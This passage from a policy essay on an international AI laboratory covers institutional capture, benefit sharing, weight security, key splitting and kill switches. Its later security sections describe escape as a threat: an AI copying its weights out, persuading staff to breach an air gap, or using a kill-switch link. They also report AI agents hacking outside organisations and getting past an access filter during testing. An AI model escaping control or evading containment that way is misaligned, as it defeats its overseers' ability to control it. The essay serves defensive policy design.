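The political scientist Randall Stone argues in *Controlling Institutions* (2011) that the IMF has formal rules for ordinary times and informal ones that let the leading state take control when the stakes are high. He had tested part of this in *The Scope of IMF Conditionality* (2008), using IMF records of loan conditions. Countries that mattered to the United States got fewer conditions, but only when they were vulnerable enough to call on American help. In other cases, the IMF's staff had broad authority.

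Stone's book adds detailed accounts of loans to Mexico, Russia, South Korea, Indonesia and Argentina, which can show who intervened and when, as statistics can't. His theory is harder to test, because whenever the United States doesn't intervene, the stakes can be said to have been low. A fair test requires researchers to decide which countries are important to the United States before they look at the loans. Even then, the United States might favour a country for the same reasons that lead the IMF's economists to treat it gently, such as the danger that its collapse would spread.

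### The removal of José Bustani

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical plants and checks that countries destroy their chemical weapons. Each member has one vote. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was its first director-general, and in 2000 the members unanimously reappointed him until 2005.

By early 2002 the United States wanted Bustani out, accusing him of poor financial management and of taking initiatives without consulting members. He had also been trying to persuade Iraq to join the treaty, which would have brought his inspectors into the country while Washington was building a case for war. He has said ever since that this was the real reason the United States wanted him removed. American officials denied it, and the OPCW did have a serious budget shortfall, though members' late payments had contributed to it.

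In March the United States asked the OPCW's executive council for a vote of no confidence in Bustani. The motion received 17 votes, with 5 against and 18 abstentions, well short of the required two thirds of the council's members. The United States then called a special conference of all members, which dismissed him on 22 April by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Abstentions didn't count towards the conference's two-thirds majority, so the votes of fewer than half the governments taking part were enough to remove him.

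The United States paid 22 per cent of the OPCW's budget, and many members feared it would stop paying if José Bustani stayed as director-general. No one can say how many votes to remove him were decided by that fear. Some governments may have agreed with the US complaints about him, and others probably thought that the organisation couldn't do its job while in conflict with its largest contributor.

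Bustani took his case to the tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes for many international bodies. In July 2003 it ruled the dismissal unlawful, on the grounds that the head of an international organization can't be independent if governments may remove him at will, and awarded him compensation. By then his successor had been in office for about a year, and the Iraq war had begun.

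### Organisations that escape their members

An organisation can also fail because its staff stop pursuing the goals its members created it for. In *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (1999) and their book *Rules for the World* (2004), Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore argue that international bodies are bureaucracies with their own expertise and authority, and that the rules and habits that make them efficient can also divert them from those goals.

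During the Rwandan genocide of 1994, peacekeeping officials in the UN secretariat treated mass murder as the breakdown of a ceasefire, because they had learned to stay impartial and rely on the consent of both sides. The UN refugee agency came to see sending refugees home as the best solution, and gradually loosened its idea of a voluntary return. In the 1990s, Rohingya refugees went back from Bangladesh to Myanmar in conditions that many of them had not freely accepted.

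One proposed mechanism is the "normalization of deviance", a term from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster. Staff make a small exception to a rule, nothing goes wrong, and the exception becomes the new standard. An AI laboratory that may continue only when it can prove the next step safe would be vulnerable to this. Its researchers would want to see their next model, and accepting a slightly incomplete proof might cause no harm the first time.

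Barnett and Finnemore chose to study organisations that had gone wrong, so their cases show how drift happens but not how common it is. Some of these failures also suited powerful members. The United States and other governments had little wish to intervene in Rwanda, and it is hard to separate the UN secretariat's caution from theirs.

Drift and capture need opposite remedies. A director whom governments can't easily dismiss is better protected from a powerful member, but also freer to ignore all the members. Outside auditors with access to the laboratory's records would help limit drift without making the director easier to dismiss, as long as no single member chose the auditors.

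### Is dominance the price of membership?

Defenders of the present system argue that a strong state will join only if it gets more influence than other members. The United States never joined the League of Nations, whose council decided by unanimity, and the League suffered badly from its absence. Stone sees international organizations as balancing the interests of the leading state against those of the other members. The others may tolerate occasional American interference at the IMF because an IMF without the United States would have less money and less authority.

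Such a bargain works only if interference is rare. Dreher, Lang and colleagues observe that too much interference would damage the IMF's reputation for independence, which makes the IMF useful for hiding favours.

Secretariats can resist dominant members. IMF staff follow economic guidelines, and oil-rich Trinidad and Tobago got no loan even while it sat on the Security Council in 1985 and 1986. Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told the Security Council in March 2003 that his inspectors had found no sign of a revived Iraqi nuclear weapons programme. Two years later the United States opposed his third term, but found almost no support and gave way. He had more standing than Bustani, and by 2005 the failure to find weapons in Iraq had proved him right.

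### The same channels in an AI laboratory

An exclusive laboratory would be more vulnerable than the OPCW or the IMF to pressure through supplies and contracts, because it would need a constant flow of equipment. If members had to apply to Washington for an export licence for each shipment of Nvidia's chips to a site abroad, the US government could slow a project it disliked without casting a vote. The Netherlands could do something similar with ASML's machines, but the effect would be slower, because cutting off chipmaking machines would not affect the chips already installed.

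A host state would have more immediate power. The United States, which would host half of the computing power under MacAskill's plan, could refuse visas to foreign researchers or apply its domestic security law to the buildings. It could also apply export controls to the laboratory's models, as it did to Fable 5. Singapore, the host that the MAGIC paper suggests, would have less reason to interfere but would be less able to resist interference from a larger country.

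The choice of contractors may matter as much as the location. If the laboratory hired a current American developer to build its models, it would depend on that company's engineers, software and training methods, and the company would remain subject to American law. In 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, and the press reported that he lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft denied that it had cut off services to the court, which later decided to replace the company's office software. The laboratory could not replace its developer in the same way halfway through a training run.

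Dominant members could still use money and staff, the older channels of influence. A member that supplied half the money could delay a payment, so the founders should collect the capital for a data centre before construction starts. Most of the people able to do the work now have jobs at American or Chinese companies, and staff on loan from those companies would expect to return. The laboratory would do better to employ them directly for long terms, as the UN did with its weapons inspectors after 1999.

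The laboratory's director would be in a position much like Bustani's, since the most important part of the job might be to stop a training run that a powerful member wanted. The treaty could allow dismissal only for listed kinds of misconduct, and only after a tribunal had examined the evidence. The tribunal would need to act before the dismissal because compensating the director a year later would not restore a decision to stop the run.

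Favours between members would be easy to arrange and hard to detect. Under MacAskill's rules, the United States would need the support of other founders for a major decision. It could offer a hesitant government a data centre, more chips or a trade concession, and some of these would look like the project's ordinary business.

The Security Council studies are a poor guide to how often a dominant member could use aid and loans to influence the other founders in MacAskill's proposal. Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland found an effect on IMF programmes only in low- and middle-income countries, and all eight of those founders are rich. Japan and Germany, for example, have little need for aid or emergency loans. The evidence applies better to MAGIC, which would be open to every country and would have many members that depend on outside finance.

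The United States also couldn't easily punish the Netherlands or South Korea without risking its own chip supply, whereas Yemen had nothing comparable to withhold. That gives the laboratory some protection that the IMF lacks, as long as American companies can't make the same machines and chips at home.

Stone's findings are more worrying. The IMF approves many loans in which the United States takes little interest, and its staff can develop habits of independence while handling them. The laboratory would make only a few large decisions, about whether to train a model, release it or halt, and the strongest members would care about nearly all of them. If powerful members take informal control when the stakes are high, the laboratory might never have the ordinary periods in which formal rules usually hold.

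## Sharing models, revenue and scientific results

Most governments would have little influence over an exclusive laboratory, whatever its voting rules. In return for accepting the ban, they could still expect scientific results, use of the laboratory's models, and money.

A scientific result is easy to copy, and nobody can take it back once others know it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, describe how the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons, developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations to protect their business. A Flemish surgeon published a similar design in 1723, and forceps became part of ordinary medical practice within ten years. Dangerous results spread just as easily, so the laboratory would have to examine each result before publishing it. For example, a better way to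 design viruses that deliver gene therapies might also help someone design a pathogen.

Users access a model by sending questions to the laboratory's computers, usually through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The laboratory can limit how many questions they send, refuse to answer some and stop the service at any time.

Money can be divided in any proportion and spent on anything. Once a government has spent its share, the money is hard to recover, but the payer can withhold the next instalment.

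Claire Dennis, who co-wrote the MAGIC paper, later led a broader study, *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), which also covers sharing the means of building AI, such as chips, data and trained people. The ban would rule out most of this for advanced systems, although technological independence is one of the main reasons poorer countries want a share in AI.

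### What the proposals promise

Hausenloy and colleagues expect early scientific breakthroughs from MAGIC, which would share them with every member after safety checks because sharing a result with one more country costs little or nothing. Profits would come later, if general-purpose systems proved safe enough to automate a large fraction of paid work. The MAGIC paper calls for "equitable" distribution but gives no formula.

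It also counts the scientific results as an incentive to join. But a country could refuse the ban and still read about a cure in a medical journal. For the results to be an incentive, MAGIC would have to keep them from non-members through secrecy or patents, and fewer patients would benefit.

MacAskill's draft treaty gives Intelsat for AGI ownership of its work, including scientific results, and lets it pass the rights to private companies. Suppose the project developed a cancer drug that earned $10 billion in profit. MAGIC would give every member the formula. Under MacAskill's plan, a non-member country with ten million people would have to buy the drug and would receive about $3.3 million of the profit, or 33 cents a person.

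Countries in good standing would get a share of profits, and could use some of the project's models and trade in AI products. Members would promise not to use AI to violate these countries' sovereignty. The draft treaty also includes "a fair share of newly-valuable resources" but doesn't name any.

The Forethought note is vague about the terms of access for countries that do not invest in the project. Its main text offers them "cheap restricted API access", but its draft treaty offers only the ability to buy access and sets no price. Prices are not among the decisions that need two thirds of the votes, so the American majority could set them. The draft also lists the right to buy chips as good as Nvidia's H100 among the extra benefits of membership. Read literally, this would stop Indian companies from buying a chip they already use unless India invested in the project.

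Dennis and colleagues calculate that a year of ChatGPT Plus, at the January 2025 price of $20 a month, cost at least 20 per cent of average annual income in low-income countries. They suggest charging less where incomes are lower, as Netflix and Microsoft do, but note that customers elsewhere could disguise their location to get the lower price.

### Dividing a trillion dollars

If MacAskill's project paid its shareholders $1 trillion in one year, about ten times what Google's parent company earned in 2024, countries in good standing would receive $100 billion through the tenth of the equity reserved for them. Half would be split equally among countries and half by population. With 190 countries and eight billion people, each country would get about $263 million plus $6.25 per resident. For a country of *N* people, that is about $263 million/*N* + $6.25 per person.

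| Population | From the equal half, per head | From the population half, per head | Total per head | Total for the country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 670,000 (Luxembourg) | $393 | $6.25 | $399 | $267 million |
| 10 million | $26.30 | $6.25 | $32.60 | $326 million |
| 130 million (Ethiopia) | $2.00 | $6.25 | $8.30 | $1.1 billion |
| 1.4 billion (China or India) | $0.19 | $6.25 | $6.44 | $9.0 billion |

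The calculation assumes that every country is in good standing and that the reserved shares pay the same dividend as the others. It also assumes that members share the reserved pool with non-members, which the draft implies by giving members every benefit that non-members receive.

The weakest assumption is that the project will pay dividends. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue. The project could spend its profits on new training runs for years, during which countries in good standing would receive nothing.

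The equal half favours small countries. It is worth more than the population half to any country, rich or poor, with fewer than about 42 million people. This may help persuade governments to sign, since each decides separately, but it is a bad way to relieve poverty. About one in ten people live on less than $3 a day, according to Gabriel and Kasirzadeh. If the whole $100 billion went to them, each would receive about $125 a year, or 34 cents a day.

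The United States would receive $520 billion on its own shares, more than $1,500 for each American, but it would have paid for those shares. Countries in good standing would pay nothing for theirs, and the $100 billion they received would equal nearly half of all official foreign aid in 2024.

Cheap access also conflicts with large dividends, because the project would have little profit to distribute if it sold access at cost. India, with its large software industry, might prefer low prices. About a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access, and countries where few people are online would do better with high prices and bigger dividends.

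### The seabed that belongs to everyone

The International Seabed Authority already has an exclusive mandate over mining the deep ocean floor beyond national waters, and a duty to share the proceeds. The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea declared the minerals there "the common heritage of mankind", and nobody may mine them without the Authority's permission.

The convention also created the Enterprise, a mining company that the Authority would run on behalf of all countries. India Environment Portal's *A treaty diluted* explains that half of the mine sites would go to the Enterprise or to developing countries, and that industrialised countries would supply the Enterprise with money and technology. Private companies and individual states could mine the other half.

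Most industrialised countries refused to join on these terms. By late 1993 enough countries had ratified the convention to bring it into force, but nearly all were developing countries, which lacked the capital and technology to mine. The *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI of UNCLOS*, adopted in July 1994, gave the industrialised countries much of what they wanted. They no longer had to finance the Enterprise's first mine or transfer technology to it, and the Enterprise had to begin mining through joint ventures on commercial terms. The United States had pushed for these changes but never ratified the convention.

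The International Seabed Authority's Enterprise has never mined anything. In 2022 the Authority was still studying how to bring it into operation step by step (*A Study Related to Issues on the Operationalization of the Enterprise*). No company has mined the international seabed commercially either. The Authority's council approved no mining at its March 2026 session and left the rules on sharing benefits unresolved, according to JD Supra's *Deep sea mining in 2026* (2026).

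The Authority has therefore had no mining revenue to share. Developing countries have mainly received training, which companies with exploration contracts must provide. A finance committee is working on formulas for dividing revenue and has proposed a Common Heritage Fund that would invest in knowledge of the ocean and in training. At the July 2026 meeting, Jamaica, Brazil and other countries insisted on keeping alternatives to the fund open, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026) reported.

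A voluntary fund helps members from developing countries attend the International Seabed Authority's finance committee, which is writing the proposals, and a technical commission. The fund was overdrawn by $115,418 on 15 June 2026, according to the Authority's *Report of the Finance Committee* (2026).

*ISA rules leave seabed mining stuck without benefit sharing* reports that when mining begins, the first revenue will go to the Authority's running costs and to developing countries whose own mines lose business. *Equity, Benefit-Sharing and Financial Architecture in the International Seabed Area* (Mpoto Bombaka and Tippet, 2026), a briefing published by Greenpeace, which opposes seabed mining, finds it uncertain whether the committee's proposals would produce the material benefits the convention leads countries to expect.

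Much of this delay happened because seabed mining was difficult and metals from land were cheap, not because of bad faith. The 1994 revision is more relevant to AI. The countries with the technology were able to renegotiate the promise before they had to deliver anything, because the scheme was worth little without them. An exclusive AI laboratory would start in a stronger position than the Enterprise if its founders handed over their models and staff at the beginning. If they only promised to do so later, they could renegotiate that promise in the same way.

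The United States, a powerful country outside the treaty, is now testing the Authority's exclusive mandate. In April 2025 The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied to the United States for a commercial permit. Members of the Authority unanimously backed the mandate in July 2026, and discussed asking an international tribunal about the legal consequences of activity outside the convention, according to IISD's *Complexity and controversy dominate talks on deep seabed exploitation rules* (2026).

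### Inducement, fairness and leverage

A laboratory's founders might share its benefits to persuade other countries to accept the ban, to be fair, or to gain power over countries that come to depend on them. A sharing rule that serves one of these purposes can defeat another.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, presents sharing as a way to attract states that are not at the frontier of AI. Most of these states would be easy to persuade because they have no frontier project to give up. China would have to close its own, and receiving $9 billion of every trillion dollars paid out would be a small return for that.

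*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which an American company builds a system that can do almost all remote work, and China threatens war if development continues. The two governments agree to let China verify that American development is moving slowly. China might also receive the previous generation of models or a direct share of American growth, but only in addition to the main concession, the slowdown.

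Part of the incentive in MacAskill's plan is that countries in good standing could keep trading in AI products, as they do now, while the others would lose that trade. Dennis and colleagues warn that a leading state could restrict technology that would otherwise have spread through the market, then offer to relax the restriction in return for an agreement that mainly protects its own lead. MacAskill means his trade rule to enforce safety standards, but a government outside the project might see little difference between that rule and the tactic Dennis and colleagues describe.

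The fairness argument for sharing benefits applies to every country, whatever it gives up. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh hold that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who had no part in making it. They base this on human rights, the duty to do good, the luck of where people are born, humanity's common stock of knowledge, and injustice in the world economy. They treat the right to a say over the technology as a separate question. Belfield mentions a simpler argument, that everyone bears some of the risk of AI and so should share in its benefits. This argument is especially strong for a laboratory with a legal monopoly, since nobody else would be allowed to build what it builds.

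Gabriel and Kasirzadeh admit that the argument from human rights weakens once people's basic needs are met. That argument would support paying Ethiopia far more per head than Luxembourg, whereas MacAskill's formula does the reverse.

Fairness and inducement also conflict when a government breaks the rules. If North Korea's government attacked a member's computers, the country's 26 million people would lose their share, though they have no control over their government. A treaty could reduce this injustice by giving medical and scientific results to everyone and attaching conditions only to equity and access.

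The founders' control would come from other countries' dependence on the laboratory's AI. Dennis and colleagues describe how a country might build its public services and economy on another country's AI, which would let the supplier threaten to withdraw it unless the dependent country changed its policies. The founders would want this power to enforce the ban, but they could use it just as easily in a trade dispute.

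### The cut-off of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no details of the security concern, but the company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic shut off both models for all customers, including Americans, to be sure of complying.

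In National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), lawyers called the export controls on these models the first known American use of such controls on a particular frontier model. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reported that American organisations regained access first, when the government let about 100 of them use Mythos 5 again in late June. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had agreed to add safeguards against cyber misuse and to give the government models to evaluate before release, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models*.

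The United States broke no promise to its allies, because no treaty guaranteed them access, but the episode is evidence of how quickly a host government can withdraw a model and whose needs it considers first. The controls lasted less than three weeks, and they hurt the United States too because they cut off American customers. Foreign users might lose that protection under an exclusive laboratory, which would probably check every user's identity for security reasons and could then cut off foreigners alone.

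MacAskill's draft treaty requires two thirds of the votes to deploy a model but doesn't mention withdrawing one, so the United States could apparently use its majority to do so under the project's own rules.

The cut-off also made relying on foreign models less attractive. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, expects it to strengthen European demands for "AI sovereignty" and to push other countries towards models they can download and run themselves, many of them Chinese. Leicht argues that if frontier AI proves decisive and Washington stays this unpredictable, other democracies will need a frontier project of their own, however costly. Making one laboratory the only permitted route would outlaw that project, so the laboratory's founders would have to offer partners a better guarantee of access than Anthropic's customers had.

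### Once the laboratory no longer needs its partners

The United States needs its partners' money, chipmaking machines and experts when the treaty is signed, but it may need them much less later. By then the money will have gone into data centres. MacAskill defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise, so a project that had built it would have less use for foreign experts. The project might eventually be able to replace foreign chip suppliers too.

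Meanwhile, the American government would gain more by breaking its promise as profits grew. Other shareholders are due $480 billion of every $1 trillion paid out, or $4.8 trillion if profits reach $10 trillion. A purely self-interested American government would keep paying only while it expected its partners' retaliation to do more financial damage than the payments.

Companies don't reliably keep early promises to share profits once those profits become more likely. *The Windfall Clause* (2019), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that AI companies commit in advance to donate part of any profits above a very high threshold. A company might agree because such profits are distant and unlikely. OpenAI had a similar rule that capped investors' returns and would have sent the excess to its non-profit parent, but it dropped the cap when it reorganised in 2025, before anyone had reached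 it.

Governments also have a poor record on aid. The UN has long asked rich countries to spend 0.7 per cent of national income on it, and in 2023 only five of 31 exceeded that target. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes AI development funds run through the UN, the World Bank and regional development banks. If these funds relied on donations, they could fall short in the same way, because governments would find it easier to withhold donations than a share of profits fixed by treaty. Even a legal right may yield only money, as Iran found with its stake in the Eurodif enrichment plant.

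Partners could also demand physical guarantees. MacAskill proposes dividing the encrypted model weights among the founders, so that two thirds would have to agree before anyone could unlock the model. This protects a stored copy, but while the model is answering questions, a usable copy has to be inside the data centre's machines, and a host government that seized the building might capture it.

Belfield suggests that participating countries could license the weights and run the model themselves, adapting it and selling access locally. A supplier that changed its mind could then refuse to provide the next model but could not easily switch off the current one. However, there would be more copies of the weights to guard.

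Automatic enforcement is less promising. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers chips that would enforce a rule to share leading models, and finds this hard without a trusted third party acting like an escrow agent. A promise not to use AI against another country's sovereignty is even harder to check. Developers could train their models to respect it, but *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) points out that current training methods sometimes fail to produce the intended behaviour. Governments also still lack a reliable way to prove to one another how their systems will act.

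A partner should therefore prefer benefits that nobody can withdraw, such as published research, cash paid early and its own copy of an older model. The founders would rather be able to withdraw them, because a country that already had its reward could restart a forbidden project. Delivering the benefits in instalments, each in return for a further period of compliance, gives both sides a reason to continue as long as each still needs something from the other.

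## Keeping the laboratory secure

An exclusive laboratory would hold the most capable models in the world, and it would have to protect them against four threats:

- theft, in which a state outside the project copies the model weights or the research, for example by hacking or by bribing a supplier;
- leaks, in which an employee passes secrets to an outsider or to their own government, which may be a member;
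- seizure, in which the country that hosts a site takes it over and uses the models alone;
- escape, in which an AI system gets beyond the laboratory's control, for example by copying its own weights to computers elsewhere.

A defence against one threat can make another worse. Armed guards would deter thieves, but in most places they would be the host country's soldiers or police, who could seize the building on their government's orders.

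### Secrecy, vetting and the air gap

Hausenloy and colleagues want MAGIC to be among the most secure places on Earth. They would cut its computers off from the internet (an air gap) and use biometric checks, cameras, patrols and special encrypted hardware. Managers would monitor researchers' lives outside work. Staff would face prison for disclosing secrets, and non-compete clauses would stop them from joining similar projects after they left.

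The non-compete clauses would add little inside the member states, where the treaty would already ban such projects. They would matter most if a researcher moved to a country outside the treaty, but courts there would have little reason to enforce them.

The air gap protects against hacking and makes it harder for an AI to escape, but it also stops customers from connecting to the models. MacAskill's project would sell access to its models. It could train them at an isolated site and run the finished versions in connected data centres, but those data centres would also hold the weights. MAGIC could avoid this problem for some years, because its first products would be scientific results that staff could check and take out of the laboratory.

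Secrecy can also hide mistakes. A researcher who sees only one part of a system might not recognise a warning sign, and one who risks prison might not report it to an outsider. According to *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, the Manhattan Project, MAGIC's precedent for secrecy, kept its secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

Vetting staff is harder in a joint project than in a national one. A national project checks its staff for ties to foreign governments, but in a joint laboratory many of those governments are members. Urenco's partners each clear their own citizens to an agreed standard. This system depends on every partner vetting well, as the Khan theft showed, and on no partner wanting to spy on the others. If China cleared the Chinese researchers and the United States cleared the Americans, neither country would screen out its own spies.

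Hausenloy and colleagues concede that including more countries may directly reduce security, which is why they would admit few people to the most advanced research. They also want a nationally diverse staff, but stricter security checks would make it harder to include people from countries whose governments the other members distrust. Forethought also lists the larger number of participants as a disadvantage compared with a purely American project, though five of the nine founding countries MacAskill proposes already share intelligence.

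Wide membership has one advantage for security, because a government that benefits from the laboratory has less reason to steal from it. MacAskill would give non-members a share of the benefits partly for this reason.

### What it takes to stop a determined state

The usual reference on protecting model weights is a 2024 study for RAND by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study, summarizes it in *Securing AI Model Weights*, which lists 38 distinct methods of attack and five security levels. According to RAND's newsletter, the methods range from simple tricks played on employees to "a military takeover", so the study covers seizure as well as theft.

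Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 3 should stop criminal gangs and rogue employees. Level 4 should stop most routine operations by the leading state hacking agencies. Level 5 is for the few operations that the most capable states make their top priority. An exclusive laboratory would probably be a target of such operations from its first day.

MacAskill's draft treaty requires even more, since it calls a model "secure" only if nobody can steal it even with a state-level cyberattack. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes level 5 more modestly, as a posture that "could plausibly thwart" such attacks.

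Companies do not publish their security levels. A speaker in *Security*, an undated talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, guessed that most leading developers were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3, with a few perhaps adopting some level 4 measures. This one person's estimate suggests how much a laboratory built from these companies would have to improve their security.

Since the RAND study, researchers have moved from defining level 5 to designing it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* lists 43 controls and aims for protection against states by 2028 or 2029. It starts with buildings, hardware and staff, which need years of planning. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft for public comment from the American standards agency NIST, compares AI data centres with older supercomputers to find gaps in existing protections. A laboratory that opened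 before this work was complete would have to either accept weaker security than its treaty promised or delay its most dangerous training runs.

Companies might need help from governments to keep out determined states, according to the 2024 RAND study, and an international laboratory could count on that help. But an agency that designed the laboratory's defences would also know how to get past them. Members would have to decide whether to trust American intelligence, for example, with that knowledge.

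### Protecting ideas as well as files

A thief who could not reach the weights might still learn how to make them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's five security levels to the techniques behind AI progress and identifies 44 ways of acquiring them. Experts consulted for the paper thought that spies and careless employees were a serious danger whatever the attacker's skill. Some of the most valuable ideas are short enough to pass on in a conversation.

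Level 4 includes strict rules on foreign travel, compulsory reporting of relationships, planting false information to trace leaks, and mandatory holidays, during which a replacement may notice what the regular employee was hiding. At level 5, researchers would do no remote work on protected ideas and might live on site. Nobody would work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, though AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. The experts mostly agreed that such measures were costly, but disagreed about whether the protection was worth it. The measures would also make it harder to recruit good researchers.

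Stolen ideas would be especially useful to a secret project that was short of chips. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a stolen training method is of little use to a thief without computing power, data and good engineers. Controls on chips would therefore limit the damage from a leak, and tight security would keep those controls effective for longer.

### Splitting the key to the weights

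MacAskill's plan would split the encrypted weights so that any six of the nine founders could unlock the model together. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* suggests using Shamir's Secret Sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979.

The laboratory would encrypt the weights with a key, which is a long random number, and then split the key. Suppose for simplicity that three people share the key 7 and that any two of them should be able to recover it. The person setting up the system chooses a straight line that equals 7 at *x* = 0, such as 7 + 3*x*. Each person receives one of its values at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Two points determine a line, so any two people can work out its value at *x* = 0, which is the key. One person has only one point, and for every possible key there is a line through that point, so they cannot tell which key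 is correct.

For six holders out of nine, the straight line becomes a curve:

*k* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + *a*₃*x*³ + *a*₄*x*⁴ + *a*₅*x*⁵

Here *k* is the key and the other five coefficients are random. Each founder receives one point on the curve. Six points determine the curve, but for every possible key, exactly one curve passes through any five points. In practice the calculation keeps only the remainder after dividing by a large prime number, which makes every key equally likely, so five founders who pooled their shares would know no more about the key than an outsider.

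The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand together would be one share short of the six needed to unlock the model. Of the 84 possible groups of six founders, 28 could unlock it without the United States, and Washington might object. Any four founders could keep the model locked by refusing to help. If they destroyed their shares and no backup existed, nobody could recover the key.

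Splitting the key protects the model only while it is encrypted. Training produces unencrypted weights inside the data centre, so the host of that site could copy them before anyone split a key. The model must also be decrypted to run, because methods for computing on encrypted data are far too slow for large models. Once six founders had let the model answer customers' questions, a host that took over the building would not need their permission again.

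Better engineering could make it harder to copy a running model. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) sets out a level 5 design for sites that only run trained models. The design divides the system into separate parts and uses data diodes, which let information pass in only one direction. It is meant to defend against foreign states, but a host that seized the site would control the building, the power supply and perhaps the staff. The host could also use the model without copying it, by asking it questions.

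### Kill switches

Founders could respond to a seizure by switching the machines off. MacAskill proposed kill switches that the leaders of every founding country could use if the United States took full control of the data centres after building AGI. Miotti also proposed a kill switch, for MAGIC, but it would let the consortium halt development or withdraw a model that became dangerous.

A remote switch needs a signal from outside the building. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) concludes that an air gap rules this out. In its design for an American government project, the president would give the order to a designated person inside. At an international site, if the host country had turned against its partners, its police could stop that person. A connection for the switch would avoid this problem, but hackers could use it to break in and the AI might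 use it to escape.

The founders could instead use chips with expiring permissions, as Aguirre proposes. A courier could bring each renewal, which would preserve the air gap. A host that turned the courier away would lose the use of the chips when the last permission expired. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that RAND considered such licensing possible, but several years away. A government that had the chips and good engineers might also find a way around the permission system.

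Giving nine governments a switch creates the risk that one of them will use it wrongly, because of a false alarm, a hack or a coup. If each had a 1 per cent chance of doing so every year, the chance that at least one did would be about 9 per cent a year and 36 per cent over five years. If two governments had to act together, the yearly risk would be at most about a third of 1 per cent, but a founder that saw a seizure under way would have to convince another before acting.

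MacAskill mentions a milder version, suggested by Lukas Finnveden, in case the United States refused the switches. Each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy only those. MacAskill doesn't say how large each share would be. If the shares followed the founders' equity, the United States would own 78 per cent of the chips, and its partners could destroy only the rest. This might deter a seizure during training, when the project needs all its computers, but it would be a weaker deterrent afterwards, because running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it.

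### One site or several

A single site has fewer entrances, employees and suppliers to watch than several would, and the laboratory could spend its whole security budget there. But a successful thief could take everything at once. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) describes frontier data centres as an unprecedented concentration of value, because each holds model weights, secret methods and training data as well as expensive machines.

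Adding sites helps against theft only if they hold different models. Suppose that each site has a 2 per cent chance each year of having its weights stolen, independently of the others. If one site in each of nine countries held the same model, the chance of its being stolen would rise from 2 per cent to almost 17 per cent a year. The risk could be higher if the extra sites had weaker defences. If each site had its own model and research programme, as in the network that Hausenloy and colleagues describe, a thief who broke into one site would get only that site's model.

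The risk of seizure is a stronger reason to use several sites. If there were only one, its host could cut every other member off from the model. If several countries held copies, the other members could carry on. The 1946 atomic plan would have spread its plants among countries for the same reason. Members should therefore accept more sites if they fear each other more than outsiders, and prefer fewer if they mainly fear outsiders.

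A neutral host is meant to provide the advantages of one site without the danger of seizure. Hausenloy and colleagues also favour Singapore for its technical skill, stable politics and competent government, but it could not defend the laboratory against a great power's armed forces. It also has too little electricity. Belfield estimates that the largest training run in 2030 will need five gigawatts, while peak demand for the whole of Singapore is about eight. The founders could put the offices there and the data centres elsewhere, but the country hosting the data centres would then control the weights.

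Training one model across several sites would create another weakness. Nobody has settled whether long-distance links between data centres can withstand attacks by the most capable states. If they can't, staff would have to carry large amounts of data between sites by hand, which could make it impractical to split a training run across several countries.

### Keeping the AI inside

Defences that keep thieves out may not contain an AI system inside the laboratory. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had broken into outside organisations' computers during testing. In one case the organisation announced the attack before the developer realised that its agents were responsible. OpenAI later reported that an agent in training had got past a filter meant to limit its internet access.

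None of these agents crossed a true air gap. They found existing routes, some of which were there because people had configured the tests badly. But the incidents show that leading developers overestimated how well they had isolated their systems and could be slow to notice a failure. LeCun's view that such incidents are mainly engineering failures is not very reassuring, because the laboratory would probably hire many of the same engineers, and MacAskill would have it hire one or more of the same companies.

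A model could also escape an air gap through the staff. It might persuade someone to connect a cable or ignore an alarm. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes keeping one person on duty to carry out emergency stops and forbidding that person to interact with the model.

### Seven safety features

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven features for an AGI project run by the US government, without taking a position on whether there should be one. Most would be harder to set up in a laboratory run by several governments.

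| Feature | How it would work in an American project | Complication in an international one |
|---|---|---|
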